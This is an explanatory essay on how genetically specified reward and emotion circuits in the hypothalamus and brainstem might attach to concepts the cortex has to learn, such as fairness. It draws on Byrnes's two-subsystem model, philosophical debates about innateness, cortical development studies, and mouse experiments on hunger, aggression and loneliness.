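# Innate instincts and a learning cortex: how built-in reward and emotion circuits could shape learned concepts such as fairness

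## The problem: innate reactions to things that have to be learned

Social emotions are the feelings people have about one another, such as envy, shame, gratitude and indignation. Many psychologists think people inherit the capacity for them, partly because they appear in every culture anthropologists have studied. But the situations that provoke them involve things people have to learn about, such as wages, exam grades and political remarks. Neuroscientists and psychologists have not settled how an inherited reaction can respond to a concept that has to be learned. The question also reopens an old philosophical argument about whether any ideas are innate.

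Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, uses an example with cookies to ask how learned understanding can trigger innate emotional reactions. Alice gets two cookies and another child, Ben, gets one. Ben is upset and says it's unfair. To reach that judgment, he has to recognize cookies, see that two is more than one, and grasp that Alice enjoys cookies as much as he does. On Byrnes's account, all of this understanding sits in the cortex, the large folded outer part of the brain, which starts out with no built-in idea of unfairness. The innate emotional reactions come from small structures deeper in the brain, and nothing in those structures represents a cookie.

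### A learner and its instincts

In the magazine Asterisk, a researcher who works on both neuroscience and AI describes Byrnes's picture of the brain as two interacting systems. The larger one, which Byrnes calls the Learning Subsystem, includes the cortex and several other structures, including the striatum, which helps choose actions. It starts with a general method of learning and almost no useful content, though neuroscientists disagree about how empty the cortex is at the start. Over a lifetime it builds a world-model, a store of concepts and predictions that people use to find the light switch in a dark kitchen or to guess that a friend will be late again.

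The smaller system, the Steering Subsystem, consists mostly of the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain, and the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. Genes lay down its circuits. For example, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2022, revised 2025) describes a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that becomes active when the body is short of food. Without any learning, these neurons produce hunger, start rewarding the cortex for getting food, and turn down fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain.

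"Reward" here means a signal that makes the actions and thoughts leading up to it more likely in future, or less likely if the signal is negative. In *Social drives 1* Byrnes gives the obvious cases, that pain is bad and eating when hungry is good, and says there are dozens more. A supervisory signal carries more information, because it supplies, after the fact, what a learning system's output should have been. For example, when a person bites into a slice of lemon, their mouth waters. If some part of the brain was predicting whether the mouth would water, the signal gives it the correct answer, and it can adjust so that next time the sight of the lemon is enough.

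The division would explain how similar learning machinery can produce very different animals. The *Asterisk* writer compares squirrels, which learn to bury nuts, with humans, who learn social deception. The learning parts of their brains have largely the same structure, but different signals train them.

### What "innate" means

Philosophers disagree about whether to use the word "innate." In *Innateness in Mind*, Peter Carruthers reports a complaint by another philosopher, Paul Griffiths, that the word conflates three ideas: that a trait develops in much the same way across many environments, that every member of the species has it, and that it is an evolutionary adaptation. Some traits have only one or two of these properties, so Griffiths would drop the word. Carruthers keeps it for discussions of the mind, where he takes it to mean "unlearned."

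Evolutionary psychologists often use "innate" more broadly. Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, call a trait innate if it reliably develops across the species' normal range of environments. The two definitions differ on things that everybody learns. Children in every society learn that fire is hot, so the broader definition, read literally, would make that knowledge innate even though it is learned.

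The narrower sense of "innate" is the useful one for Ben's case. In this sense, a reaction is innate if the genome specifies it and it develops without the person having to learn it from experience of what they are reacting to. It doesn't have to be present at birth, and later learning can change it. For example, Carruthers mentions that people innately dislike bitter tastes but can come to enjoy them.

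Even if every culture has an idea of fairness, that idea could still be learned. Every culture has to divide food among people who want more of it, and people who face the same problem could learn roughly the same lesson.

Everyone in this debate accepts that the mind has some innate structure. As Carruthers points out, the ability to learn cannot itself be learned from nothing. Laurence and Margolis (2015), in *Concept Nativism and Neural Plasticity*, quote the philosopher W. V. Quine's remark that even "the behaviorist is knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms." They argue that empiricists and nativists disagree about what those mechanisms are like. Empiricists think that a few general-purpose systems produce nearly all human concepts. On this view, a child's concepts of number and of a person acting on purpose differ only because they come from different experiences.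 Nativists think that people also have many innate concepts, many special-purpose learning systems, or both. Laurence and Margolis are nativists, and the domains they think likely to have such concepts or systems include emotions, status, norms and morality.

Byrnes sounds like an empiricist about the cortex and a nativist about the hypothalamus and brainstem. He therefore has to explain how innate circuits could react to concepts that have to be learned.

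### Three claims in tension

The problem comes from holding three claims at once:

1. Evolution has given people specific emotional reactions to social situations.
2. People learn the concepts with which they understand those situations.
3. Nothing in the genome can settle in advance which neurons will come to carry a learned concept.

Each is plausible on its own. Byrnes's main example of an evolved social reaction is a drive to feel liked or admired. He observes that children crave admiration from a very young age, even when it brings them nothing. Adults also want admiration for more than its usefulness. Byrnes says he would be far more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thought well of him than that some obscure bureaucrat did, even one better placed to help him. He also thinks the desire exists in all cultures. In his view, it varies between people as sensitivity to pain or hunger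 does, and is nearly absent in some psychopaths. These are everyday observations, not experiments, but they count against the idea that people want admiration only because they have learned that it is useful.

Specific examples make it hard to deny that people learn the relevant concepts. Byrnes imagines that an acquaintance, Rita, says something about politics that seems to imply he is stupid. To take offense, he has to understand Rita, politics, grammar, and how people hint at things without saying them.

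A pattern of activity in the cortex represents Rita's insult, and that pattern is supposed to set off a reaction in the hypothalamus or brainstem. But learning determined which neurons form the pattern. Byrnes (2024), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, compares the contents of the cortex to a vast number of unlabeled entries of the form "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823." The same insult would correspond to different entries in another person's brain. The genome evolved long before Rita was born, so it can hardly contain wiring instructions for the neurons that represent her remarks.

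Byrnes argues that the brain could learn this connection too, but only if it had a signal to learn from. In the lemon case, the signal is the mouth watering when the juice arrives, but an insult comes with nothing like the juice to set off a reaction. To learn which patterns in the cortex correspond to insults, the brain would need something that already marks the moments when an insult has occurred, and it's unclear what in the brainstem could do that. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem, borrowing the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's term for the question of how symbols connect to the things they stand for.

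The three claims contradict one another only if we also assume that an innate circuit can respond to a learned concept only through a connection that was either laid down in advance or trained by a signal that already depends on the concept. Most of the interesting disagreement is about whether to accept that assumption or give up one of the claims.

### Which claim to give up

Tooby and colleagues reject the idea that people learn all the relevant concepts. Their argument starts from David Hume's point that no description of how things are settles how they ought to be. The badness of a snakebite, or of a partner's infidelity, is not a feature of the outside world that the senses can detect. An animal that treats some outcomes as better than others must therefore get at least its basic valuations from its evolved makeup. Byrnes would agree up to this point, but the next step is contested.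 A valuation has to be a valuation of something, they argue, so natural selection could not build in a preference for distance from snakes without also building in some means of recognizing snakes. They count that means of recognition as a skeletal concept. By the same reasoning, jealousy requires an innate concept of a sexual rival.

Children in American cities often develop fears of snakes, spiders and the dark, but rarely of cars, stoves and stairs, which do injure them. A general-purpose learner trained on local dangers should show the opposite pattern, so this is some evidence for an innate influence on fear.

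But a snake has a characteristic shape and way of moving, which a fairly crude detector could pick up. Tooby and colleagues expect evolution to economize in this way, through "minimal sufficient specification," the least machinery that will pick out the right objects. They suggest that in principle a single sensory cue could start the sorting of people into male and female, with the rich adult concepts forming afterwards. Byrnes could accept nearly all of that, and he would say that the cue belongs to the brainstem and the concept to the cortex. But neither an unfair division of cookies nor Rita's remark has a characteristic look, so simple detectors make the innate-concept view more believable for snakes than for fairness.

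The psychologist Steven Pinker starts from a similar position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* places him with Tooby and Cosmides among defenders of massive modularity, the view that the mind consists of many specialized systems, typically with innate concepts of their own. In the lecture *The Blank Slate, the Noble Savage, and the Ghost in the Machine*, Pinker (1999) argued that learning itself depends on innate design, since a parrot and a child both hear speech but only the child is equipped to extract a grammar from it. In *The Moral Instinct*, Pinker (2008) extended the approach to morality, treating fairness as one of a handful of evolved moral themes that everyone shares, though cultures differ in how they rank the themes and where they apply them. He is less explicit than Tooby and colleagues about the question at issue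 in Ben's case, which is whether the concept of fairness is itself innate or whether only the emotions that lead people to it are.

Strong empiricists deny that people have evolved reactions specific to social situations. Pinker's lecture quotes the psychologist John B. Watson, who boasted in 1925 that he could train any healthy infant to become any kind of specialist, from doctor to beggar, and the anthropologist Margaret Mead, who wrote in 1935 that human nature was almost unbelievably malleable. Present-day empiricists are more careful. Laurence and Margolis cite the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who holds that all concepts are learned, and the cognitive scientists Timothy Rogers and James McClelland, who allow for a few built-in responses such as a liking for fat and sugar. But someone can deny innate concepts and still accept innate social emotions. To dissolve the puzzle, an empiricist has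 to deny those emotions too and say that Ben's distress grew out of simpler rewards, perhaps because he has learned that children who get the smaller share stay hungry.

A motive could be acquired, but Tooby and colleagues complain, with some justification, that people who say this rarely explain how, or from what.

Byrnes thinks the reactions are evolved and the concepts are learned. He accepts that the genome doesn't specify where the brain will store "insult" or "unfair," so he looks for another way an innate circuit could get the information. In the cookie case, a signal that Alice is pleased might be enough, and the circuit wouldn't need to represent cookies. The 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* is his latest attempt at a full sketch. He admits that a critic could instead take the puzzle as a reason to reject learning from scratch. Part of his argument for his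 solution is that he can't think of another that fits the rest of his model of the brain, so that part depends on the model being right.

Byrnes is interested in how the genome solves this problem because of its relevance to AI. The same problem arises for a programmer who wants a learning system to pursue some goal in the world, because nobody can specify beforehand what form the system's knowledge will take. Byrnes hopes that programmers can copy evolution's solution. The *Asterisk* writer adds that this solution will help AI safety only if future AI works in a broadly brain-like way.

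### Envy, jealousy and indignation

Ben's "unfair" could express several different feelings, and an explanation of one need not explain the others. Envy is displeasure that someone else has what one lacks. Jealousy, in the strict sense, is the fear of losing someone's affection or attention to a rival. If Ben's grandmother handed out the cookies and he minds that she seems to prefer Alice, he is jealous, and a third cookie might not make him feel better. In everyday English, "jealous" can mean either feeling, and Byrnes uses the word this way when he first discusses the cookies. The anthropologist Donald Brown, whose survey of human universals Pinker cites, lists envy and sexual jealousy separately.

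Indignation is anger at treatment that a person regards as wrong. Ben can feel it for himself or for a third child who got no cookie, whom he has no reason to envy. Pinker identifies the moral frame of mind by two feelings, that the rule applies to everyone and that anyone who breaks it deserves punishment. He also reports the biologist Robert Trivers's suggestion that anger evolved to protect people against cheats, who take favors and don't return them.

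Envy requires much less. Byrnes gives a recipe for it that he calls massively oversimplified: if a person is not happy and becomes aware that someone else is, issue a negative reward. The recipe doesn't refer to any rule or to what anybody deserves. A circuit that followed it would make Ben miserable about Alice's second cookie whether she had stolen it or earned it by washing the dishes, whereas indignation depends a good deal on which she did.

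## How much of the cortex is learned

Byrnes claims that the cortex starts out with almost no useful content. Neuroscientists have argued about claims like this for decades, usually over whether the whole cortex does the same job on different inputs or whether evolution built each part for its own task.

### Mountcastle's proposal

In 1978, the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle observed that the areas of cortex that process sound look much like the areas that process touch, control muscles or handle language, with the same layers and types of cells. He suggested that they look alike because they all perform the same operation. On this view, visual cortex is visual because signals from the eyes arrive there, and motor cortex is motor because its outputs run to the muscles. The essay *How uniform is the neocortex?* quotes a summary of his argument from *On Intelligence*, a popular book by Jeff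 Hawkins. The modern version, the common cortical algorithm hypothesis, holds that all regions of the cortex run roughly the same learning procedure on different inputs.

The hypothesis is compatible with a good deal of innate structure. Mountcastle accepted that genes specify how the regions connect to one another and to the rest of the brain. This wiring influences what each region can learn. For example, a region that receives signals from both the eyes and the neck muscles can learn how the view shifts when the head turns, but a region that receives neither can't. Regions can also differ innately in how fast they learn or how many neurons of a certain type they have. Every learning procedure also has biases. A procedure that groups together whatever moves together will pick out objects quickly, even if it starts with no information about any particular object.

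People who argue about whether the cortex is "uniform" can therefore mean at least three different things:

- **Uniform tissue:** the anatomy is the same everywhere.
- **One learning procedure:** every region learns in the same way, whatever its anatomy.
- **No built-in concepts:** nothing in the cortex stands for faces, cookies or fair shares until the person has learned about them.

A cortex could start with or without built-in concepts, whether it uses one learning procedure or ten. Byrnes's explanation of Ben's reaction requires the cortex to have no built-in concepts, or at least none of unfairness. Much of the best-known evidence is about the tissue and the learning procedure rather than built-in concepts.

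### Ferrets that saw with auditory cortex

The most famous experiments are by the neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and his collaborators, and are described in *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023). In one-day-old ferrets, the researchers diverted nerve fibers from the eye into the auditory part of the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses to the cortex. When the ferrets grew up, their auditory cortex responded to visual signals. Patches of it responded most strongly to lines at particular angles, as patches of visual cortex normally do, and the connections between neurons came to resemble those in visual cortex. The researchers had not operated on the cortex itself, so the new input must have caused the change.

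A follow-up experiment tested whether the ferrets could use this cortex to see. The researchers rewired one side of the brain and trained the animals to respond differently to lights and sounds. Destroying the ordinary visual pathway to the cortex on that side had little effect on how well they detected lights. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex made them much worse at detecting lights, though they could still detect sounds.

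Makin and Krakauer think the ferrets' auditory cortex already had a general ability to detect signals and applied it to a new input, rather than taking on a new function. The ferrets only had to tell a light from a sound, which doesn't require sensitivity to the angles of lines. Makin and Krakauer quote the original experimenters, who thought that the primary sensory areas might "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality."

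Makin and Krakauer argue against a flexible cortex on the grounds that auditory and visual cortex were already doing the same basic thing. But if they were, Mountcastle was right about those two areas.

It is less clear whether he was right about the rest of the cortex. In *Frequently Asked Questions* (2014), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and two colleagues, who are among the best-known critics of uniformity, list several problems with generalizing from the ferrets. The primary sensory areas might share a way of recognizing patterns that the frontal cortex lacks. The rewired cortex kept some of its original properties, and the ferrets' vision had defects. The surgery also relied on vision and hearing sharing some of the chemical cues that guide growing nerve fibers. Marcus and his colleagues knew of no one who had routed visual input to an area as different as the prefrontal cortex,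 which is involved in planning and decisions. Understanding who deserves what probably depends on areas far from primary auditory cortex, so I would not rest much of the case on the ferrets.

*How uniform is the neocortex?* raises another possibility, that the cortex behaves like stem cells. Stem cells start out alike, but each carries instructions for becoming many kinds of cell, and its surroundings determine which instructions it follows. Every patch of cortex might likewise carry a ready-made program for vision, which visual signals switch on. The essay's author used to find this likely, but changed his mind after a single method, training artificial neural networks on large amounts of data, succeeded at recognizing images, producing speech and playing Go. Those successes show that general learning procedures can do very different jobs, but they are weaker evidence that the cortex uses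 one.

### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Faces are a better test for built-in concepts, because evolution would likely favor a built-in concept of a face. Adult humans and macaques have patches of cortex that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects, and these patches are in roughly the same places in every member of a species. Many researchers took that consistency as a sign that the patches are innate.

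Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues (2017), in *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, scanned four normally raised macaques as they grew, starting in the first weeks of life. Stable face patches appeared only at about 200 days of age. Before then, the same spots responded about equally to faces and other objects. The spots became selective for faces mainly because their response to other objects declined.

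*Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (Arcaro, Schade and colleagues, 2017) describes a companion experiment in which three macaques were raised without seeing any faces. Their caretakers wore welders' masks, and a curtain hid the other monkeys in the room, though the three could still hear and smell them. They had toys, moving fur-covered surrogate mothers and several play sessions a day, so general deprivation is unlikely to explain the results.

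In the scanner, the three face-deprived monkeys showed weak, inconsistent or no face patches, while the normally raised monkeys reliably showed four or five. But the face-deprived monkeys did have regions that responded to hands, bodies and scenes, in about the usual places. Their hand regions were larger than normal on average. When shown pictures, the normally raised monkeys looked mostly at faces, while the face-deprived monkeys looked mostly at hands, which they had seen every day.

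The simplest interpretation is that a monkey's cortex develops regions for whatever the monkey sees often and cares about. Another is that the face patches are innate but waste away without use. Arcaro and colleagues allow for both, writing that experience is needed for the "formation, or maintenance" of the patches. Face patches appear late in normal monkeys, which counts against the second interpretation but doesn't rule it out, because other researchers have recorded individual face-selective neurons in monkeys as young as 39 days. Newborns' preference for looking at faces is compatible with either interpretation, since circuits outside the cortex might produce it.

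Evolution can't have prepared monkeys for writing, as it might have for faces and hands. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (Arcaro and Livingstone, 2024) reviews evidence that young monkeys trained to tell human symbols apart develop regions for those symbols, again in consistent places. People who can read have a region for text that illiterate people lack, and children who played a lot of Pokémon developed regions selective for its characters. So neither a dedicated region nor a consistent location is good evidence of an innate concept.

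### What is there early

Something still has to explain why the regions end up in the same places. In *A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth*, Arcaro and Livingstone (2017) looked for an explanation in two newborn macaques, aged 10 and 18 days. Video clips produced almost no measurable response in most of the monkeys' visual cortex, so the researchers measured which parts of the cortex became more and less active together while the monkeys were at rest. By comparing the results with detailed maps of the same monkeys' brains made more than a year later, they could distinguish 16 visual areas in the newborns, grouped into the two main processing streams found in adults. The areas were also arranged as maps of the visual field, with neighboring parts of the cortex handling neighboring parts of the scene. This organization was in place months before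 the monkeys would develop face patches.

In their 2024 review, Arcaro and Livingstone explain how such a map could determine where a face patch forms. Neurons that handle the center of gaze respond best to small, curved shapes, while those that handle the edges of vision respond best to large, straight ones. Monkeys look directly at faces, which are full of curves, so they should learn about faces mostly in the part of the map that handles the center of gaze. They should learn about scenes, which fill the whole field of view, elsewhere. Every normally raised monkey would then develop a face patch in the same place without needing to inherit a concept of a face. Tooby and colleagues' broad definition might count such a patch as innate, even though it would be learned.

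Arcaro and Livingstone think the whole cortex develops as experience acts on built-in maps. They have good evidence for this in vision, but it is still mostly a proposal for areas far from the senses.

The best evidence for early structure in humans comes from O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*. They scanned 130 awake infants at about two months of age while pictures from 12 categories loomed toward them, and rescanned about half of them at nine months. The categories included cats, birds, trees, shopping carts and rubber ducks, with three pictures of each. After discarding scans with too much head movement, they had usable data from 101 infants at two months and 44 at nine months.

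The researchers found that even in two-month-old infants, pictures from the same category produced more similar patterns of activity in the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, than pictures from different categories. The patterns also separated living things from objects. Their correlation with a simple living-versus-nonliving division (where 1 is a perfect match) rose from about 0.20 at two months to 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults, after accounting for differences in the pictures' size, elongation, color and compactness. An area on the side of the brain that helps adults recognize objects showed no such categories in the infants, so the cortex doesn't seem to develop in a simple order from basic features to complex ones.

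A nativist can point out that two-month-olds are very young and see poorly. O'Doherty and colleagues also doubt that experience explains everything, and suggest that evolution may have adapted the visual cortex for telling categories apart. But two-month-olds have already been awake for several hundred hours, and the researchers found that artificial neural networks trained on images, including one trained without labels, matched the infants' brain activity better than untrained networks did. So features like these can be learned just from looking at things. The comparison can't show that infants did learn them, because evolution could have tuned the cortex to the same regularities that the networks learned from images.

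A third possibility is that general biases explain much of the result. If human infants have something like the macaques' early preference for curves in one part of the map and straight lines in another, their brains could start to distinguish animals from supermarket shelves with little experience and no concept of an animal. The researchers controlled for four visual features, but curvature was not one of them. Some such bias must help explain the result for shopping carts, since nobody thinks that infants inherit a category for those.

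Scans of newborns could help to separate these explanations. The macaque experiment would be more decisive, but repeating it with children would be unethical. A distinctive pattern of activity also doesn't by itself show that an infant has a concept. O'Doherty asked of infants who see cats, "do they know what that is, what it means?" in The Transmitter's *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age*.

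### The case against uniformity

Pinker objects to the idea of a purely general learner by comparing a child with a parrot, which never learns grammar from the speech it hears. The child must have something the parrot lacks, but the comparison doesn't show what. It could be an innate grammar, a wiring plan that brings the right signals together, a bias toward certain patterns, or an innate interest in other people's voices. A defender of the common cortical algorithm can accept any of these except the innate grammar.

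Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) make a more specific objection in *The atoms of neural computation*, pointing out that after almost four decades neuroscientists still hadn't agreed on whether the cortex has a standard circuit. They propose that it contains many kinds of building block, each suited to a different kind of computation. In their *Frequently Asked Questions* they list ten of these computations, including recognizing patterns, holding things in working memory, and putting events in order.

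Variable binding, which means attaching a particular item to a placeholder, is the computation on their list that matters most for fairness. "Alice got more than Ben" and "Ben got more than Alice" contain the same people and the same relation. To know which of them has a grievance, the brain has to keep track of who fills which role. A system that only recognized which things were present would confuse the two sentences, so Marcus and colleagues have a point that recognizing patterns isn't enough. But they call their list a preliminary guess, and they describe several rival theories of how neurons might do the binding. One sufficiently powerful learning procedure might still perform all ten computations.

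The anatomical evidence is firmer. The main excitatory neurons in the prefrontal cortex have up to 23 times as many spines, the small protrusions where they receive signals, as those in primary visual cortex. The mix of inhibitory neurons and the local wiring also differ. In motor cortex, the strongest local connections run downward from the upper layers, while in the sensory areas many run upward. The claim that the cortex is uniform tissue is therefore false if taken literally. It is less clear whether these differences are settings of one learning procedure or signs of several. A 23-fold difference is large for a setting, but we can't tell from anatomy alone what rule the neurons use to learn.

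*Competing programs shape cortical sensorimotor–association axis development* (Tsyporin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests how some of the differences arise. The researchers studied gene activity in the developing cortex of several species and concluded that two genetic programs compete to shape it. One starts near the front of the brain and the tips of the temporal lobes, spreads inward, and produces association cortex, the areas involved in abstract thought. Signals arriving through the thalamus start the other, which forms the areas for sensation and movement and blocks the first program there.

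*Cortical territories compete in developmental space race* (Barker, 2026) describes several tests of this model. In mice engineered to lack the structures that connect the thalamus to the sensorimotor cortex, the association areas grew larger. Opossums, which have no primary motor cortex, have association cortex in its place. In a dish, mouse neurons from the two kinds of territory repelled each other unless the researchers had removed one of two proteins. Zoltán Molnár, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the research, told Barker that the model is incomplete until it accounts for the development of the thalamus.

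If the model is right, genes give association cortex a distinct character early in development, rather than only connecting identical pieces of tissue. But part of the result fits Mountcastle's view, because input from the thalamus turns a patch of cortex into a sensory area. The genes involved guide nerve fibers, help cells stick together and build connections. They may influence how a region learns, but nothing in the findings suggests that they supply it with concepts.

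### What the genome has room for

Another argument for learning is that the genome is too small to describe a brain. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries 2 bits, and the whole genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has somewhat under 100 billion neurons. If each makes 1,000 connections, a conservative figure, there are roughly 100 trillion connections. Picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, because 2^37 is about 137 billion. A complete list of connections would take about 3.7 quadrillion bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

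The genome can't contain a list of the brain's connections, but that doesn't mean people have to learn most of what they know. Zador argues that the genome encodes most animal behavior in compressed form, and that animals are born with highly structured brains that let them learn quickly. A short rule such as "connect to the neurons next to you" can specify billions of connections at once. Marcus and colleagues describe families of molecules that could give neurons something like identity tags, so that a modest number of genes could produce very precise wiring.

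The argument is therefore much weaker against a few innate concepts than against a complete innate wiring diagram. Nobody knows how many bits it would take to specify a concept of unequal shares, but it might well fit in the genome's 750 megabytes.

### What the fairness question needs

Byrnes's explanation of Ben's reaction requires only that concepts as specific as "she got more than I did" be learned, not that the whole cortex be uniform. Such concepts could still be learned if the cortex contained all ten of Marcus's building blocks, laid out by competing genetic programs. A built-in circuit for variable binding would even make it easier for Ben to learn who got what.

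Some of the ingredients could also be innate, such as a rough sense of quantity and some idea that other people have goals. Ben would still have to combine these with what he knows about cookies, and later about wages and exam grades. To connect to the concept, an innate circuit that reacted to getting less than someone else would still have to pick out the right combination from everything else he had learned.

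If the cortex had an innate concept of unequal shares in a predictable place, genes could wire it directly to an emotional reaction, and the problem would largely disappear. None of the brain studies described here looked for such a concept. They mostly concern vision, where experience mattered a great deal even for faces. The best evidence for such a concept would probably come from behavior, particularly infants' expectations about how people share.

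## What innate circuits outside the cortex detect and do

If Ben had to learn what an unfair share is, the innate part of his reaction probably comes from the hypothalamus and brainstem. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes assigns more than 90% of the brain to the Learning Subsystem, which leaves less than 10% for the Steering Subsystem. Neuroscientists know a good deal about how some of the Steering Subsystem's circuits work in mice, but much less about them in people.

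### Simple tests

An innate circuit can only react to signals that stayed consistent as it evolved. A hormone in the blood or the smell of a rival is much the same for every mouse in every generation, so genes can specify a response to it in advance. In rodents, according to *Neuroanatomical Substrates of Rodent Social Behavior*, the hypothalamus receives information about smells through the amygdala, and about touch and pain through the brainstem. It also receives signals from the prefrontal cortex, but these are harder for an innate circuit to use because their meaning depends on what the animal has learned.

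Innate circuits can also use vision, if the test is simple. A mouse that sees a dark disk grow quickly on a screen overhead freezes or runs for shelter, even if it has spent its whole life in a cage. The superior colliculus, a brainstem region that receives signals directly from the eyes, helps trigger the response. This works without a concept of a hawk because few harmless things loom that quickly above a mouse.

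Detectors that rely on simple tests make mistakes. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* gives the example of a detector for venomous spiders, which would also respond to centipedes and would miss a venomous spider that looked odd and sat still. Byrnes thinks people have similarly crude detectors for other people, which respond to faces, voices and ways of walking.

When a circuit detects what it tests for, it can release hormones, change the heart rate, start a movement, shift attention, or send a reward signal. Its output can also train other parts of the brain. Often one small group of neurons does several of these things at once.

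### Hunger and fullness

Hunger is the best example because neuroscientists understand it better than any social feeling. Two kinds of neuron, both named after proteins, are mixed together in the arcuate nucleus, a small cluster of cells at the bottom of the hypothalamus. AgRP neurons promote eating, and POMC neurons suppress it.

The hunger neurons become more active when an animal's fat stores run down, because fat cells release leptin, a hormone that makes these neurons less active. Mandelblat-Cerf, Ramesh and colleagues (2015), in *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking*, recorded from mice that could eat whenever they liked. Mice eat mostly at night, and the hunger neurons fired about five times as much in the afternoon as in the morning.

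Krashes, Koda and colleagues (2011), in *Rapid, reversible activation of AgRP neurons drives feeding behavior in mice*, used a virus to give AgRP neurons an artificial receptor that responds to an otherwise inactive drug. Injecting the drug activates these neurons specifically. The researchers injected well-fed mice during the day, when mice normally eat little. In the next half hour, the mice ate nearly four times as much as controls. They also burned less energy for about eight hours. With two injections a day for five days, mice gained 4.6 grams, a lot for an animal that weighs about 25 grams. They lost it all within five days of the last injection.

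The injections also made the mice work for food. Krashes and colleagues had taught them to get a pellet by poking their noses into a hole, and then raised the number of pokes required for each pellet from one to four, then seven, and so on. Well-fed mice with active hunger neurons kept going about as long as mice that had fasted for a day. If the cage contained no food, they spent hours digging and visiting the places where food usually was. Poking a hole to get pellets can't be innate. The hunger neurons made food worth pursuing, and the mice used whatever they had learned about getting it.

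Mice don't need training to eat when their AGRP neurons are activated. In the experiments of *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011), researchers made these neurons sensitive to light and used light to activate them, a technique called optogenetics. Activating just 800 of them made mice eat voraciously within minutes, the first time the researchers tried it. The mice ate rather than drank, and they ate more when the light activated more neurons or stayed on for longer.

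Activating the fullness neurons reduced food intake and body weight. In *Activation of temperature-sensitive TRPV1-like receptors in ARC POMC neurons reduces food intake*, stimulating one subset of these neurons reduced the amount seven mice ate in an hour by about 70%.

Krashes and colleagues also found that switching the hunger neurons off makes hungry mice eat less. Adult mice that lose these neurons altogether starve within days, according to *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking*. But *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* notes that destroying them in newborn mice has very little effect on eating. A young brain can apparently develop another way to control food intake, so even a powerful innate circuit may be replaceable if it is lost early enough.

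*Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* explains that AgRP neurons, which drive hunger, become much less active within seconds when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, often before it takes a bite. The mouse keeps eating because the neurons have already released NPY, a chemical messenger whose effects outlast the neurons' activity. A laboratory mouse presumably has to learn what its food looks like, so learned information must reach even this basic circuit.

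### Attack, sex and parental care

The hypothalamus contains similar groups of neurons for dealing with other animals. *Hypothalamic control of innate social behaviors* (Mei, Osakada and Lin, 2023) reviews those for sex, parenting and aggression. Animals do these things without training, and members of a species do them in much the same way. But Wei, Talwar and Lin (2021) stress in *Neural circuits of social behaviors* that the behaviors are also flexible.

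In 2011, Dayu Lin and her colleagues used light to activate neurons in one part of the ventromedial hypothalamus of male mice. The mice attacked other males, which is normal, but they also attacked females and an inflated glove. When the researchers suppressed neurons in this area, the males fought less. In 2014, a group led by David Anderson found that weak activation of some of the same neurons made males mount other mice, while stronger activation made them attack. A male could switch from mounting to attacking during a single encounter as the researchers turned up the light.

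Other groups of neurons affect behavior just as strongly. After ejaculating, male mice of one laboratory strain usually take about five days to regain interest in sex. When Nirao Shah's group activated certain neurons in the preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, the males resumed mating almost at once. Male mice that have never mated often attack pups. When Catherine Dulac's group activated another set of preoptic neurons in such males, the males groomed the pups instead. Destroying those neurons made both males and females much less interested in caring for pups.

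The glove shows that attack neurons need to represent very little. Their activity makes a mouse attack, and other cells have to detect whether there is a rival to attack. Mice detect rivals largely by smell. Many of the signals pass through the medial amygdala, where, according to *Transcriptionally defined amygdala subpopulations play distinct roles in innate social behaviors*, genetically distinct types of cell contribute to different social behaviors. At least part of the amygdala therefore seems to have a good deal of innate structure, which fits poorly with Byrnes's placement of the amygdala in the Learning Subsystem.

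### How a mouse knows it has company

The need for company is closer to a human social emotion. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, separated female mice from their sisters for up to five days and then reunited them. Mice that had been separated for longer spent more time interacting afterward, but one hour of reunion was enough to make up for five days of separation.

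The researchers found two groups of neurons in the preoptic area that resembled the neurons for hunger and fullness. "Isolation" neurons were active while a mouse was alone and went quiet when a companion arrived. "Reunion" neurons did the reverse, and most of them were of a type that inhibits other neurons. Some reunion neurons connected directly to the isolation neurons and so could switch them off.

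When Liu and colleagues activated the isolation neurons in mice that already had company, the mice sought more contact. They also avoided a chamber where these neurons were activated, which suggests that the activity was unpleasant. Suppressing the neurons in isolated mice weakened their response to a reunion. Activating the reunion neurons also weakened this response, and mice liked the chamber where that happened. However, suppressing the reunion neurons did not make mice more sociable, perhaps because the method missed many of them or because something else can also satisfy the need for company.

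Stimulating the isolation neurons' connections to the habenula, a region involved in unpleasant feelings, made mice avoid a place but didn't change how much they ate or socialized. Stimulating their connections to the arcuate nucleus suppressed eating and had no other detectable effect. What we might call loneliness in a mouse is therefore several separate effects that normally occur together.

Liu and colleagues then asked how a mouse can tell that it's alone. Blind mice responded to isolation about as strongly as sighted ones. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider still behaved when reunited as if they had been completely alone. But a drug that dulled touch made reunited mice take longer to be satisfied, and mice that lacked certain touch-sensitive neurons reacted less to isolation.

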